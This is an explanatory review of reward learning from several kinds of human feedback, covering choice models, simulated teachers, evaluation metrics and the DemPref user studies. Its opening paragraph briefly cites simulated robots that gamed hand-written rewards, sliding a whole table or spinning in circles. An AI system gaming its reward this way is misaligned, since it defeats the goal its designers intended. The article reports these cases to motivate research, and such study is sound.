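# Simulated humans and real participants in the evaluation of reward learning from several feedback types

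## What is learned from several kinds of feedback, and how is success measured?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses a person's behaviour to work out what they want, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. The system learns a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to behaviour the person would like better, and then plans or trains to score well. Goals written in advance have often gone wrong in robotics. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles.

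Much of the early work on reward learning used a single type of feedback, usually demonstrations of the task. But people can also compare, correct, rate and interrupt, and newer methods combine several of these feedback types. Many studies that claim one combination beats another rely first on simulated humans, which are programs that generate feedback from a reward function the experimenter has fixed. Some of these studies then test the method with people. To judge either kind of result, readers need to know what the system infers from each feedback type and which metric the study uses to measure success.

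### One task, five kinds of feedback

A robot arm might carry a cup of coffee across a desk for a person who wants the cup kept low and well away from an open laptop. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses these two wishes as separate test tasks. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds an upright cup and some distance from a bystander.

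Most methods describe the arm's path by a few measured quantities called features, such as height above the table or distance from the laptop, and write the reward as a weighted sum of them. The designer supplies the features, so learning what the person wants means estimating the weights, which only the person knows. Mehta and Losey instead train a neural network to score paths, which lets the arm learn preferences for which nobody programmed a feature.

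In a demonstration, the person holds the arm and guides it through the whole motion, which covers height, the laptop and everything else at once. But people cannot attend to all of these together. Someone who concentrates on the laptop may let the cup drift up and down, and the system can easily infer that the person doesn't care about height. Merker and colleagues build their method around the fact that demonstrations cover some features better than others.

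For a comparison, the arm shows two paths and the person picks one. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that the answer carries at most one bit of information. But a comparison can isolate a single question. If both paths run at the same height and only one crosses the laptop, the choice reflects the person's preference about crossing the laptop.

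A person gives a correction by pushing the arm while it is moving, for example down toward the table. Traditional controllers treat such a push as a disturbance and return to the planned path once the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats it as evidence that the planned path, and so the reward behind it, was wrong. But pressing the cup down may also swing it toward the laptop, and a system that takes every part of the push as intended will learn something the person never meant.

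The simplest rating is approval or disapproval of what the arm just did. People seem to rate against their expectations, so disapproval means roughly "worse than I expected", and someone might approve of a path on the first day but disapprove of the same path after a week of practice. A stop command gives even less information. When the person hits the off switch as the cup nears the laptop, the system learns that standing still is better than what the arm was about to do, but not which path would have been good.

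How much each type of feedback narrows down the reward depends on how much of it is given. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a teacher who never errs. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest possible reward functions, because each one ranks the demonstrated path above every alternative from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, because they can rank any two paths. Stop commands narrowed down the reward least in both cases. But in a grid world with lava, they gave better results than randomly drawn comparisons, because the stops clustered at the edge of the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

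### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all five types of feedback as choices from a set of options and assume that people tend to choose options with higher reward. The options are shown explicitly in a comparison but are implicit in other types of feedback. For example, someone who hits the off switch could have left the arm alone. Since a reward function scores paths rather than button presses, the framework also needs a rule, called the "grounding", that turns each option into a path.

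| Feedback type | What the person could have chosen | The path each choice stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Any path the arm can take | The path shown |
| Comparison | Either of the two paths on display | The path picked |
| Correction | Any push at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Rating | Approve or disapprove | Approve: the path taken. Disapprove: the path the person expected |
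| Stop command | Stop, or do nothing | Stop: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the full planned path |

The implicit sets are modellers' guesses about which options the person had in mind, and these guesses differ. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models the person as choosing when to stop from every moment in the run. Under this model, a late stop is also evidence that the earlier part was acceptable, which the two-option version in the table leaves out.

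The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where the reward is that of the option's path. The number β, the rationality coefficient, describes how reliably the person picks the better option. For a comparison between paths A and B, the formula reduces to:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Suppose the path around the laptop is worth 1 more than the path over it. The person picks the better path about 52% of the time at β = 0.1 and 73% of the time at β = 1. At β = 10, they make about one mistake in 22,000 answers. Choices are random when β is 0 and always correct when β is infinite.

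The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling every reward and halving β changes nothing. A β of 1 in two studies therefore need not describe equally careful people. Bıyık and colleagues use a β of 0.02 for demonstrations and in effect 1 for comparisons. They also test a variant in which people may answer "About Equal". With their settings, when two paths differ in reward by 1, the probability of choosing the better path is 50%, the worse path 12%, and "About Equal" 38%. Allowing "About Equal" removes more than half of the wrong answers people would give if they had to choose a path.

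Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form with a maximum entropy argument. If the only assumption is that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount, many probability distributions fit, and the exponential form is the one that adds no further assumption. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller β. This is a decent reason to use the formula when the modeller knows nothing else about the person, but it is not evidence that people actually err this way.

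The formula produces random errors, or noise, which are most common when the options are close in value and tend to cancel out as answers accumulate. Someone who consistently overlooks the laptop has a systematic bias, which more feedback of the same type will not remove.

### Multiplying the evidence

To learn from feedback, the system starts with a range of candidate reward functions and computes, for each, how probable the person's feedback would be if that candidate were the truth. Bayes' rule then shifts belief toward the candidates that make the feedback probable. With several feedback types, the standard method multiplies:

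P(all feedback | reward) = P(demonstrations | reward) × P(comparisons | reward) × P(corrections | reward) × …

Each factor has its own set of options and can have its own β. Mehta and Losey's neural-network version adds up one training loss per feedback type. This serves the same purpose as multiplying the factors, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

For example, suppose two candidates remain and are equally likely: either the person minds the laptop, or the person just wants the shortest route. Under each candidate, the favoured path is worth 1 more than the other. If the person picks the detour in one comparison, then at β = 1 the probability that the laptop matters rises from 50% to 73%. Multiplying in a stop command that discriminates equally well raises it to 88%, and a third agreeing signal raises it to 95%. If the designer had set β to 10, the first answer alone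 would have raised it above 99.99%, even if the person had picked the detour by mistake.

The multiplication is valid only if all the sources express the same reward function and, given that function, a mistake in one piece of feedback does not make a mistake in another more likely.

Both conditions can fail. Bıyık and colleagues cite a driving study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did. A demonstration and a comparison from the same driver then imply two different reward functions, and the product is a compromise that may match neither. Errors are correlated when they have a common cause. A person who cannot see the far edge of the laptop will misjudge it while demonstrating, comparing and correcting. In the example above, if the comparison and the stop command both came from the same misperception, the stop command added no information and the belief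 should have stayed at 73%.

Jeon and colleagues point out that the simple product also loses information. When people can give any type of feedback, their choice of type is informative too. Someone who uses the off switch when they could have given a nudge probably expects something bad to happen. Jeon and colleagues call this choice of type "meta-choice" and model it as another reward-rational choice.

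### Order, weight and the next question

A fusion strategy, or rule for combining feedback types, must specify the order of the types, the weight of each, and which type to ask for next.

The order in which feedback is collected matters because the system uses what it has already learned to choose its questions, even though multiplying the same factors gives the same product in any order. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, for a person who follows the choice formula, taking demonstrations first and then selecting comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration contributes the same information whenever it arrives, but an early one helps the system choose better questions. Mehta and Losey cite this theorem to support their default order of demonstrations, then corrections, then comparisons.

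The weight depends mostly on β, as the jump from 73% to 99.99% shows. Ghosal and colleagues observe that earlier work tended to leave β at 1 or use the same fixed value for all feedback types, and propose measuring it for each type. Mehta and Losey's method instead compares each demonstration or correction with artificially distorted copies of itself, and the number of copies determines how much that feedback type counts. In their experiments, all types count equally.

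Systems usually choose the next question by expected information gain, asking whatever should most reduce the uncertainty about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues show that this favours questions whose answer the system cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. A comparison of two paths that pass the laptop at almost the same distance is a poor question because the person cannot answer it confidently. The designer can also subtract a penalty for the person's time from each question's expected information gain, and stop asking when no remaining question would gain more than its penalty.

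The same criterion can select a feedback type as well as a question. In grid-world simulations with error-free answers, Jeon and colleagues found that it favoured demonstrations first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that the ranking depends on β, so starting with demonstrations is not always best. When a person is very noisy, comparisons carry more information than demonstrations, even if β is the same for both. A near-random choice among all possible paths provides almost no information, while a noisy choice between two well-chosen paths still provides some.

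### What counts as success

Four outcome measures recur in this literature:

- Regret is the ground-truth reward lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. If the best possible path scores 10 and the arm's path scores 7, regret is 3.
- Cosine alignment compares the learned weights w with the true weights v by the angle between them: (v · w) / (|v| × |w|). It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated weights and −1 for opposite ones. Palan and colleagues average it over all the weights the system still considers possible.
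- Task return is the total ground-truth reward that the system's behaviour earns. Regret is the gap between this and the best achievable return.
- Questionnaire ratings record what participants thought of the robot or of the teaching process.

Alignment and regret don't always match. If the person gives equal weight to height and laptop, but the system has learned to weight only height, alignment is still a fairly high 0.71, even though the arm carries coffee straight over the laptop. Conversely, slightly wrong weights cause no regret if the best path stays the same.

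Measured success also depends on the test environment. If the laptop is always on the left during training, "avoid the laptop" and "keep right" earn identical scores until somebody moves the laptop. Larian and colleagues prove that a single environment can leave this ambiguity no matter how much feedback the person gives. Like Jeon and colleagues, they measure regret in environments that the system did not see while learning. Regret is also in the units of the reward function, so raw figures from different studies are not comparable. Merker and colleagues rescale their results by dividing the ground-truth reward of the highest-ranked paths by the range of rewards across the test set.

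Regret, alignment and return all need a ground-truth reward, a reward function that the experimenter fixes and uses for scoring, but questionnaires do not. Regret cannot be computed for a real person because nobody can observe the weights that describe what that person wants. Palan and colleagues therefore used different measures in simulation and with real participants. In simulation, they chose the true weights and reported alignment. In the user study, 15 participants rated statements such as "The robot did what I wanted" on a seven-point scale. Both results can favour the same method, but because the measures differ, comparing them cannot show whether the method's advantage was as large with real participants as in simulation.

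Researchers can get a ground truth with people by assigning them one. Merker and colleagues told 12 participants the four objectives of the coffee task, showed them three example paths chosen under the ground-truth reward, and scored what the system had learned against that reward. They also used rating scales and the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload. The drawback of this design is that participants act out someone else's wishes. The instruction "Stay close to the table" also does not specify how much height to trade for distance from the laptop, so part of the measured error may come from how participants understood the instructions.

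A simulated human removes these difficulties because the experimenter knows the true reward, can compute every measure that depends on it, and can repeat the experiment at will. Bıyık and colleagues ran each simulated comparison of two question-selection methods 100 times, and recruited 15 and 12 people for the corresponding user studies. Ghosal and colleagues had seven participants. But Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users chose between paths using the choice formula above, which the learner also used to interpret their answers.

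## How is a simulated human built, and what do simulation-only studies report?

An experimenter simulates a person by choosing a reward function, writing a rule that turns it into feedback, and deciding what mistakes the rule should make. The noisy-choice formula that Bıyık and colleagues used is one such rule. Some simulators are simpler and never make mistakes, while others plan with an inaccurate model of the world. Many give only comparisons as feedback, so the simplest cases below involve a single feedback type.

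### The oracle, and a 10% that belongs to the learner

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using judgements about which of two clips, each one to two seconds long, showed better behaviour. Paid contractors made these judgements in some runs. Other runs used an oracle, a few lines of code that add up the true reward over each clip and pick the clip with the larger sum. If the sums are equal, as happens fairly often in games where points are rare, the oracle labels the clips equally good. Contractors took three to five seconds per judgement, while the oracle's were immediate.

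This oracle makes no errors. The paper does contain a 10% error rate, but it sits in the learner's model of the human. When the learner fits a reward function to the answers, it assumes a 10% chance that the person responded at random:

P(person picks A) = 0.9 × P(A under the choice formula) + 0.05

Half of random answers are right by chance, so the assumption means that 5% of answers are wrong even when one clip is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues added the term because human raters make some errors however large the reward difference is, whereas the error rate under the plain formula approaches zero as the difference grows.

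Later work sometimes misreports this. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a 10% mislabelling rate, implemented by switching preference labels. That would mean twice as many errors and would put them in the data. The difference matters when judging how much error the method can tolerate, because the oracle runs contained no wrong labels.

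### Six teachers and one pair of clips

A simulator that really does flip 10% of its answers arrived four years later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for learning from comparisons, with two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. All of its "teachers" are one program with different settings. Given two clips, the program works through four steps:

1. If even the better clip has a total reward below a skip threshold, discard the question.
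2. If the two totals differ by less than an equality threshold, answer "equal". The learner records this as half a vote for each clip.
3. Otherwise, draw an answer from the choice formula, using a weighted sum S = Σ γ^(H−t) × r_t as each clip's reward, so that later steps count for more. Here H is the number of steps in the clip, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all steps count the same.
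4. With probability ε, flip the answer.

Two invented five-step clips of the coffee-carrying arm illustrate what the settings do. In clip A, the arm starts well clear of the laptop and then drifts toward it, with rewards of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 7. In clip B, it starts badly and finishes well, with rewards of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3, for a total of 6.

| Teacher | Setting changed from the oracle | Answer to "A or B?" |
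| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | None (β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0) | A every time |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A 73% of the time, B 27% |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B every time |
| Skipping | Skip threshold, here 8 | No answer |
| Equal | Equality threshold, here 2 | "Equal" |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | A 90% of the time, B 10% |

The values of β, γ and ε come from Lee and colleagues, and the two thresholds are made up for this example. The myopic teacher prefers B because it multiplies the first step's reward by only 0.66 and the last step's by 1, which gives weighted totals of 5.06 for A and 5.44 for B. The effect grows with clip length. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps carry more than half of the total weight.

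Of the six, only the myopic teacher has a systematic bias that gives wrong answers. It would choose B every time. The stochastic and mistaken teachers make random errors. The mistaken teacher is wrong on 10% of questions, whether they are hard or obvious, while the stochastic teacher errs mostly on close ones.

Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time to isolate its effect, but the program also allows combinations. A teacher with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 would pick A about 43% of the time.

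They ran two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, ten times with each teacher. Both did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal teachers, and often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On the harder of the walking tasks, which used a four-legged robot, the algorithms learned more from the skipping and equal teachers than from the oracle. Forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips can be worse for the learner than labeling them as equal.

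### What do the settings rest on?

Lee and colleagues justify each teacher with a short observation about people, for example that someone may remember the end of a clip best or press the wrong button. They offer no measurements to support a γ of 0.9 over 0.99, or an ε of 10% over 2%, and they acknowledge that the individual teachers may not match real behaviour exactly.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call the B-Pref benchmark a promising step but object that it is not based on human data and that none of its simulations draws on research on cognitive biases. They also argue that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A doctor might judge an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and a person's energy and motivation change during a session. B-Pref does not simulate these changes during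 a session.

How much this objection matters depends on what the benchmark is for. B-Pref doesn't need human data to serve as a stress test, because an algorithm that breaks down when 10% of labels are wrong is fragile, whatever mistakes people actually make. But an algorithm that beats another on B-Pref may not beat it with people, because the ranking could easily depend on which errors the experimenter chose and how often they occur.

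Some simulators have been checked against human choices. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) simulates people who compare two chatbot responses. A neural network scores the responses, and the choice formula turns the scores into answers. The network predicted human choices with 75.5% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 74.8% on its harmlessness data. About a quarter of the recorded choices therefore differed from the network's predictions, but the accuracy alone doesn't show how much of this came from the network's mistakes and how much from disagreement among the raters. Even so, readers can use these figures to judge how closely the simulator matches people, which they can't do with a setting such as ε = 0.1.

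The same paper notes that a simulator that draws its answers at random will keep changing its answer to a repeated question, which one person is unlikely to do. Its answers are more like those of a pool of raters than those of an individual. The same is true of B-Pref's stochastic teacher. These random errors are easier to average out than a real person's consistent mistakes would be.

### People who plan badly

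Comparing two finished clips takes no planning, but demonstrating a task does. A simulator of demonstrations therefore needs a way to choose actions, and the usual one is the Bellman update. It computes the value of each state s from the values of the states s′ that could follow:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ × V(s′)]

The value of a state is the expected reward of the best available action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. The program repeats this calculation until the values converge, then uses them to choose actions. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, so only the next few steps count when γ is low.

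In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate biased people by changing one part of this equation at a time. They define eight deviations, including noisy choice, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. Ghosal and colleagues reuse three others, each of which involves some hidden assumptions.

**Myopia** lowers γ. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 3 that is four steps away is worth 2.88 now, so the planner waits for it instead of taking an immediate reward of 1. At γ = 0.5, the distant reward is worth 0.19, so the planner takes the 1. Chan and colleagues also test a version that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores later rewards. The myopic planner looks forward and overweights the beginning, which is almost the reverse of B-Pref's myopic teacher, who looks back over a clip and overweights its end. At γ = 0.5, the planner would value the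 rewards in clip A at 4.88 and those in clip B at 1.06, so it would choose A, whereas the B-Pref teacher chose B.

**Extremal bias** replaces the sum of present and future reward with a maximum:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max[r, (1 − α) × r + α × V(s′)]

When α is close to 1, a path is worth only its best moment. A route with rewards of 0, 5 and 0 then beats one with 2, 2 and 2, although its total is lower. Chan and colleagues cite research on the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge a pleasant experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. The formula counts the peak but gives the end no special weight. It also ignores a penalty if a reward comes later, so a path with a reward of −10 followed by 5 is worth 5.

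**Optimism** changes the probabilities, so that good outcomes seem more likely than they are:

P′(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × [r + γ × V(s′)])

Suppose carrying the cup over the laptop causes a spill 10% of the time, and a spill is worth −2 and a clean pass 0. The simulated person plans as if the risk were 1.5% when ω = 1, and as if it were 45% when ω = −1, which makes them a pessimist.

Evidence from psychology supports these tendencies in at least some settings, but it doesn't provide values for α or ω, and neither study estimates them from participants. Chan and colleagues instead vary each parameter from mild to extreme and report the whole curve. One reason they give for using simulation is that people have a mixture of biases, so they can't assign a particular one to a participant.

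Their main experiment used 20 small random worlds, each with 64 candidate reward functions, and produced two results. First, if the learner knew exactly how the simulated person's planning was distorted, seven of the eight deviations had some setting at which the demonstrations were more informative than perfectly rational ones. A driving simulation shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in almost the same way under all four candidate reward functions, so the learner found out almost nothing about the reward. One who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and this behaviour gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the reward.

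The second result, which is more worrying for studies of reward learning, is that a learner that wrongly assumed a biased person was merely noisy could draw worse conclusions than if it had ignored the demonstrations. A learner that assumed the right type of bias often did much better, even if it got the strength wrong. This problem can't arise in a simulation where the learner and the simulated human share the same choice formula.

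Ghosal and colleagues extend these biased planners to comparisons and stop commands, generating both from the same distorted values as the demonstrations. They use the planners to test whether fitting β can make up for a bias, a question best discussed alongside their user study.

### Six feedback types and no participants

Metz and colleagues simulate six types of feedback, more than the other studies, in ten environments: six walking, running or swimming robots, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. For each environment, they train several agents on the true reward and keep the best as "experts". They then use copies of the agents saved at different stages of training to produce 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, with behavior ranging from clumsy to skilled. Programs turn these clips into feedback.

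| Feedback type | How the program makes it | Where the noise goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Sorts the clips' discounted total rewards into ten equally wide bins, scored 1 to 10 | The rating |
| Comparison | Prefers the clip with the higher total and drops pairs that are nearly tied | The totals, so close pairs flip most often |
| Correction | Restarts from the clip's first state with each expert, and keeps the best run if it beats the clip | The totals |
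| Demonstration | Takes the same expert runs without the original clip | The recorded states and actions |
| Description | Groups similar moments into 10,000 clusters and reports each cluster's average reward | The cluster's reward |
| Descriptive preference | Prefers the cluster with the higher average reward | The clusters' rewards |

Some of these are very different from what a person would do. A correction here is a complete replay by an expert, which has little in common with a push on a robot's arm. A description amounts to a numerical score for an averaged position and action, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such scores would be hard to collect from people. Volume is also a problem, since 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

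The noise is Gaussian, and its size is a fraction of the range of possible values. The paper calls this fraction β, and a higher β means more errors, the opposite of the rationality coefficient. For ratings, the program cuts the distribution off at 1 and 10, which biases ratings toward the middle of the scale. At a noise level of 0.25, a clip whose true rating is 10 gets about 8 on average, because the noise can only lower its rating, and a clip whose true rating is 1 gets about 3. This bias probably does little harm, since it compresses the scale without changing the order of the clips.

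Noise enters through the reward for every feedback type except demonstrations. For these, Metz and colleagues add noise to the recorded states and actions of an expert run, which they call a simplistic assumption. The robot may be unable to perform the resulting motion, whereas a person who demonstrates badly still produces a physically possible one.

For each feedback type, the researchers trained a neural network to predict reward, trained a new agent on those predictions, and measured how much true reward the agent earned. With noise-free feedback, agents trained on some types matched the experts in three environments, but results in other environments, such as those with the Swimmer and Ant robots, fell well short of training on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best on Swimmer. Comparisons, the standard choice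 in this field, had no general advantage.

This ranking is hard to generalize to people. A simulated description gives the learner the true reward, averaged over a small region, at 10,000 points, whereas a simulated comparison reveals only which of two totals is larger. The descriptions may have done well only because they reveal the reward function most directly, which a real person cannot do.

As noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Those learned from descriptions were more stable, and those learned from demonstrations started with a low correlation and lost less. But correlation was a poor guide to the agents' performance. On the Humanoid robot, agents came close to the experts even though the learned rewards correlated less well with the true reward than on the other robots. On Ant, the correlation was high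 but the agents' behaviour was mediocre. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise makes the network less likely to overfit to tiny differences between clips.

They also tried a rating rule closer to how people seem to judge, which compares what happened with what an expert would be expected to achieve from the same starting point. On the walking and running robots, this rule gave nearly the same scores as the total reward, which the main experiments use.

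In a fairly small test of combining feedback types, the researchers averaged the predictions of all six reward networks, and in a second version gave more weight to the networks that were more certain. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the combination matched the best single type and clearly beat the average of the single types. On Walker2d, a walking robot, it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse. The success on HalfCheetah is modest, because combining all six types would help only someone who doesn't know which one is best.

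Earlier trials on HalfCheetah, with a simpler set-up and four runs each, hint that one cause of failure is the plain average, which gives weak and strong feedback types equal weight. Corrections were the weakest type in those trials. Every pair that left them out did better than either type alone, while combinations that included them did less well.

The paper presents itself as the first strong indicator of the potential of multi-type feedback. It has broad evidence on single feedback types, but its tests of combined types produced one success and one failure, both without human participants. Metz and colleagues recommend fitting the simulated noise to measurements of real people.

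### A teacher who already knows the answer

In 2026 Larian and colleagues asked which feedback a perfect teacher should give. They analyzed how far each feedback type narrows down the reward and presented an algorithm that chooses which demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stop commands to give the learner.

Each piece of feedback from a teacher who never errs becomes an inequality in which the preferred path must score at least as high as the alternative. The algorithm lists all the inequalities that feedback could produce across a set of training environments. It picks the environment that covers the most inequalities, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most new ones until the whole list is covered. Then it selects individual pieces of feedback in the same greedy way.

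The researchers tested this on 50 grid worlds and 50 layouts with lava, holding out ten of each for evaluation, and compared it with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. In the held-out grid worlds, the selected feedback led to zero regret with every feedback type, while random feedback left substantial regret. In the lava layouts, regret was close to zero. Stop commands were the least efficient type there, requiring feedback from 12 environments on average, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations.

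Mixing demonstrations with a second feedback type also brought regret to nearly zero. But in the grid worlds, the selected demonstrations alone had already brought it to zero, so the experiment could not show a benefit from combining types. It does support the claim that choosing environments and questions well matters a great deal, at least for an ideal teacher.

All of the feedback came from a program that knows the true reward weights, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. A real person would also struggle to act as this teacher, because the algorithm needs the weights as numbers before it can choose what to teach. There would be little need for reward learning if people could write those numbers down.

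### One reward function behind every answer

All of these simulators, from the oracle to the biased planners, derive every type of feedback from a single reward function. The feedback types therefore can't reflect different goals, the way they did for the drivers who wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. To reproduce those drivers' feedback, a simulator would need one reward function for demonstrations and another for comparisons.

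The biased planners come closest, because a demonstration by a myopic or optimistic planner can look as if it served a different goal. But the underlying goal is the same, and a learner that knows the bias can recover it. Metz and colleagues' experts create another small mismatch. Ratings come directly from the true reward, while demonstrations come from agents that trained on that reward without fully mastering it. On Walker2d, the four experts' scores ranged from about 3,700 to 5,900. Metz and colleagues consider this potential mismatch the biggest limitation of their simulator, but it is a mismatch in skill, since the ratings and demonstrations are both based on the same reward.

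Simulation favors methods that combine feedback types because each additional type provides more evidence about the right target. The added feedback can mislead the learner only through noise, poor skill or a bias that the experimenter chose to include. With a real person, an additional type may also reflect a different target.

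## Does starting with demonstrations and then asking for preferences work with real people?

DemPref is a good test of whether combining feedback types works with people as well as in simulation, because its designers ran both simulations and user studies. The algorithm learns first from one or more demonstrations and then from preferences, which are the person's answers when asked to compare pairs of paths. Palan and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and Bıyık and colleagues later added a better way to choose questions and a theorem about which feedback to collect first.

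Studies with real participants tested only two of the main claims in this work: that adding comparisons improves on demonstrations alone, and that a better rule for selecting comparisons makes them easier to answer. The claims that a demonstration speeds up learning from comparisons, and that it should come first, rest on a proof and experiments with simulated humans.

### How the algorithm works

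DemPref treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and begins with all possible sets of weights equally likely. A demonstration then multiplies the belief in each candidate set w by

exp(β × w · Φ)

where Φ lists the demonstrated path's total on each feature, so w · Φ is the reward that this candidate assigns to the path. At β = 0.02, the default that Bıyık and colleagues use for demonstrations, the effect is gentle. If one candidate gives the demonstrated path 50 points more than another does, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of 2.7. A single comparison shifts the odds just as far when the two candidates favour different paths by one point each.

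DemPref's update leaves out how well all the other possible paths score under the same w, which also affects the probability of a demonstration under the full choice formula. The belief therefore peaks at weights proportional to the demonstrated path's feature totals, which may not be the true weights. Suppose someone cares equally about keeping the coffee cup low and keeping it away from the laptop, but the desk is so small that even the best path scores 9 for lowness and 3 for distance. After a perfect demonstration, the most likely weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, and the comparisons have to correct this.

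In the second stage, each comparison updates the belief through the choice formula. The original version selects each pair by "volume removal", looking for two paths where either answer would rule out as much of the remaining belief as possible.

Palan and colleagues also tried a refinement called iterated correction. It keeps the demonstration on screen as a third option, asks for a ranking of all three paths, and carries the top-ranked path over to the next question. In simulation, this helped most when the demonstration was poor. On one task, 10 questions with iterated correction taught as much as about 20 without it. They did not include it in the user study, so the only evidence for it comes from simulated humans.

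### One demonstration in place of 10 to 25 comparisons

Palan and colleagues simulated three tasks: driving on a highway among other cars (Driver), landing a spacecraft on a pad (Lunar Lander), and reaching for a target with a robot arm while staying low and clear of a box (Fetch). The learner received zero, one or three demonstrations, followed by comparisons that a simulated human answered using the choice formula. The researchers ran each condition eight times and measured the cosine alignment between the learned weights and the weights they had chosen.

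One demonstration and 10 comparisons gave the same alignment as 30 comparisons alone on Driver, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Fetch, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons, depending on the task. The paper describes runs of 25 comparisons, so the figures of 30 and 35 presumably come from longer runs.

Further demonstrations were less useful. Three demonstrations worked better than one on Lunar Lander, but on Driver only during the first 10 comparisons. On Fetch, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, arguing that good ones are much harder to provide on Fetch and that several poor ones concentrate the belief in the wrong place.

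But an optimiser, not a person, generated these demonstrations by searching for the path with the highest true reward, so clumsy control of the arm can't be the reason. The explanation could still be right in another sense, since finding a good motion for a robot arm is also hard for an optimiser, which may return a mediocre one. The generated demonstrations did vary on the other two tasks, where the researchers generated 100 demonstrations and picked out the best and the worst to test iterated correction. They report no such check for Fetch.

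The shortcut in the update suggests another explanation, which neither DemPref paper tests. Three similar demonstrations pull the belief toward their feature totals three times as strongly as one does, even if all three are perfect. If this is the cause, a lower β or the full choice formula would fix the problem, and better demonstrations would not help much. The Fetch result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a person gave three demonstrations.

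### What 15 people preferred

For the user study, Palan and colleagues recruited 15 people, six with some robotics experience, to teach a physical Fetch robot the same reaching task. Each participant trained the robot once with each of two systems, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. One system learned from five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the arm from a keyboard. The other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers then trained the robot in simulation on each learned reward function and showed participants three of the resulting motions, in a different layout from the one used for teaching.

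Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and would rather use DemPref for a similar task in future (p = 0.0201 on both questions). They did not rate it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about the wait, because the system needed about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or 11 minutes for all 15. One participant found the comparison questions hard to understand.

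The researchers had chosen these amounts of feedback so that a simulated human would teach the reward about equally well with either system. With real people, DemPref did better. The most likely reason is that the simulated demonstrations came from an optimiser, while the real ones came from people who could barely control the arm. If so, the simulation overestimated what five demonstrations would teach. The comparison is only rough, though, because the systems tied on alignment in simulation, whereas participants judged behaviour in a new layout.

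In several cases, the system that learned from demonstrations alone put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one of the two test layouts, the obstacle was closer to the robot, and the robot didn't reach for the target because the learned penalty for going near the obstacle outweighed the reward for getting there. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training layouts and better features would fix this. DemPref had the problem much less, which they take as a hint that comparisons work better than demonstrations when features are poorly designed.

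A simulation by Mehta and Losey suggests the opposite, at least when the learner lacks a feature altogether. They had 500 simulated humans teach a robot arm with one demonstration and 10 comparisons. When DemPref lacked one of the three features that mattered, its performance fell as it received more comparisons, because it could not represent the missing feature and interpreted every answer in terms of the other two.

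The user study supports adding comparisons to a demonstration, but it doesn't test the speed-up from the simulations. No participant taught the robot with comparisons alone, so we don't know how many comparisons a person's demonstration replaces. If it replaced 10, as in the Fetch simulation, it would save seven and a half minutes of waiting, at 45 seconds per comparison. But people need time to learn the controls, and their demonstrations are probably worse than the optimiser's, so the saving could easily be smaller. A bad enough demonstration might make teaching take longer.

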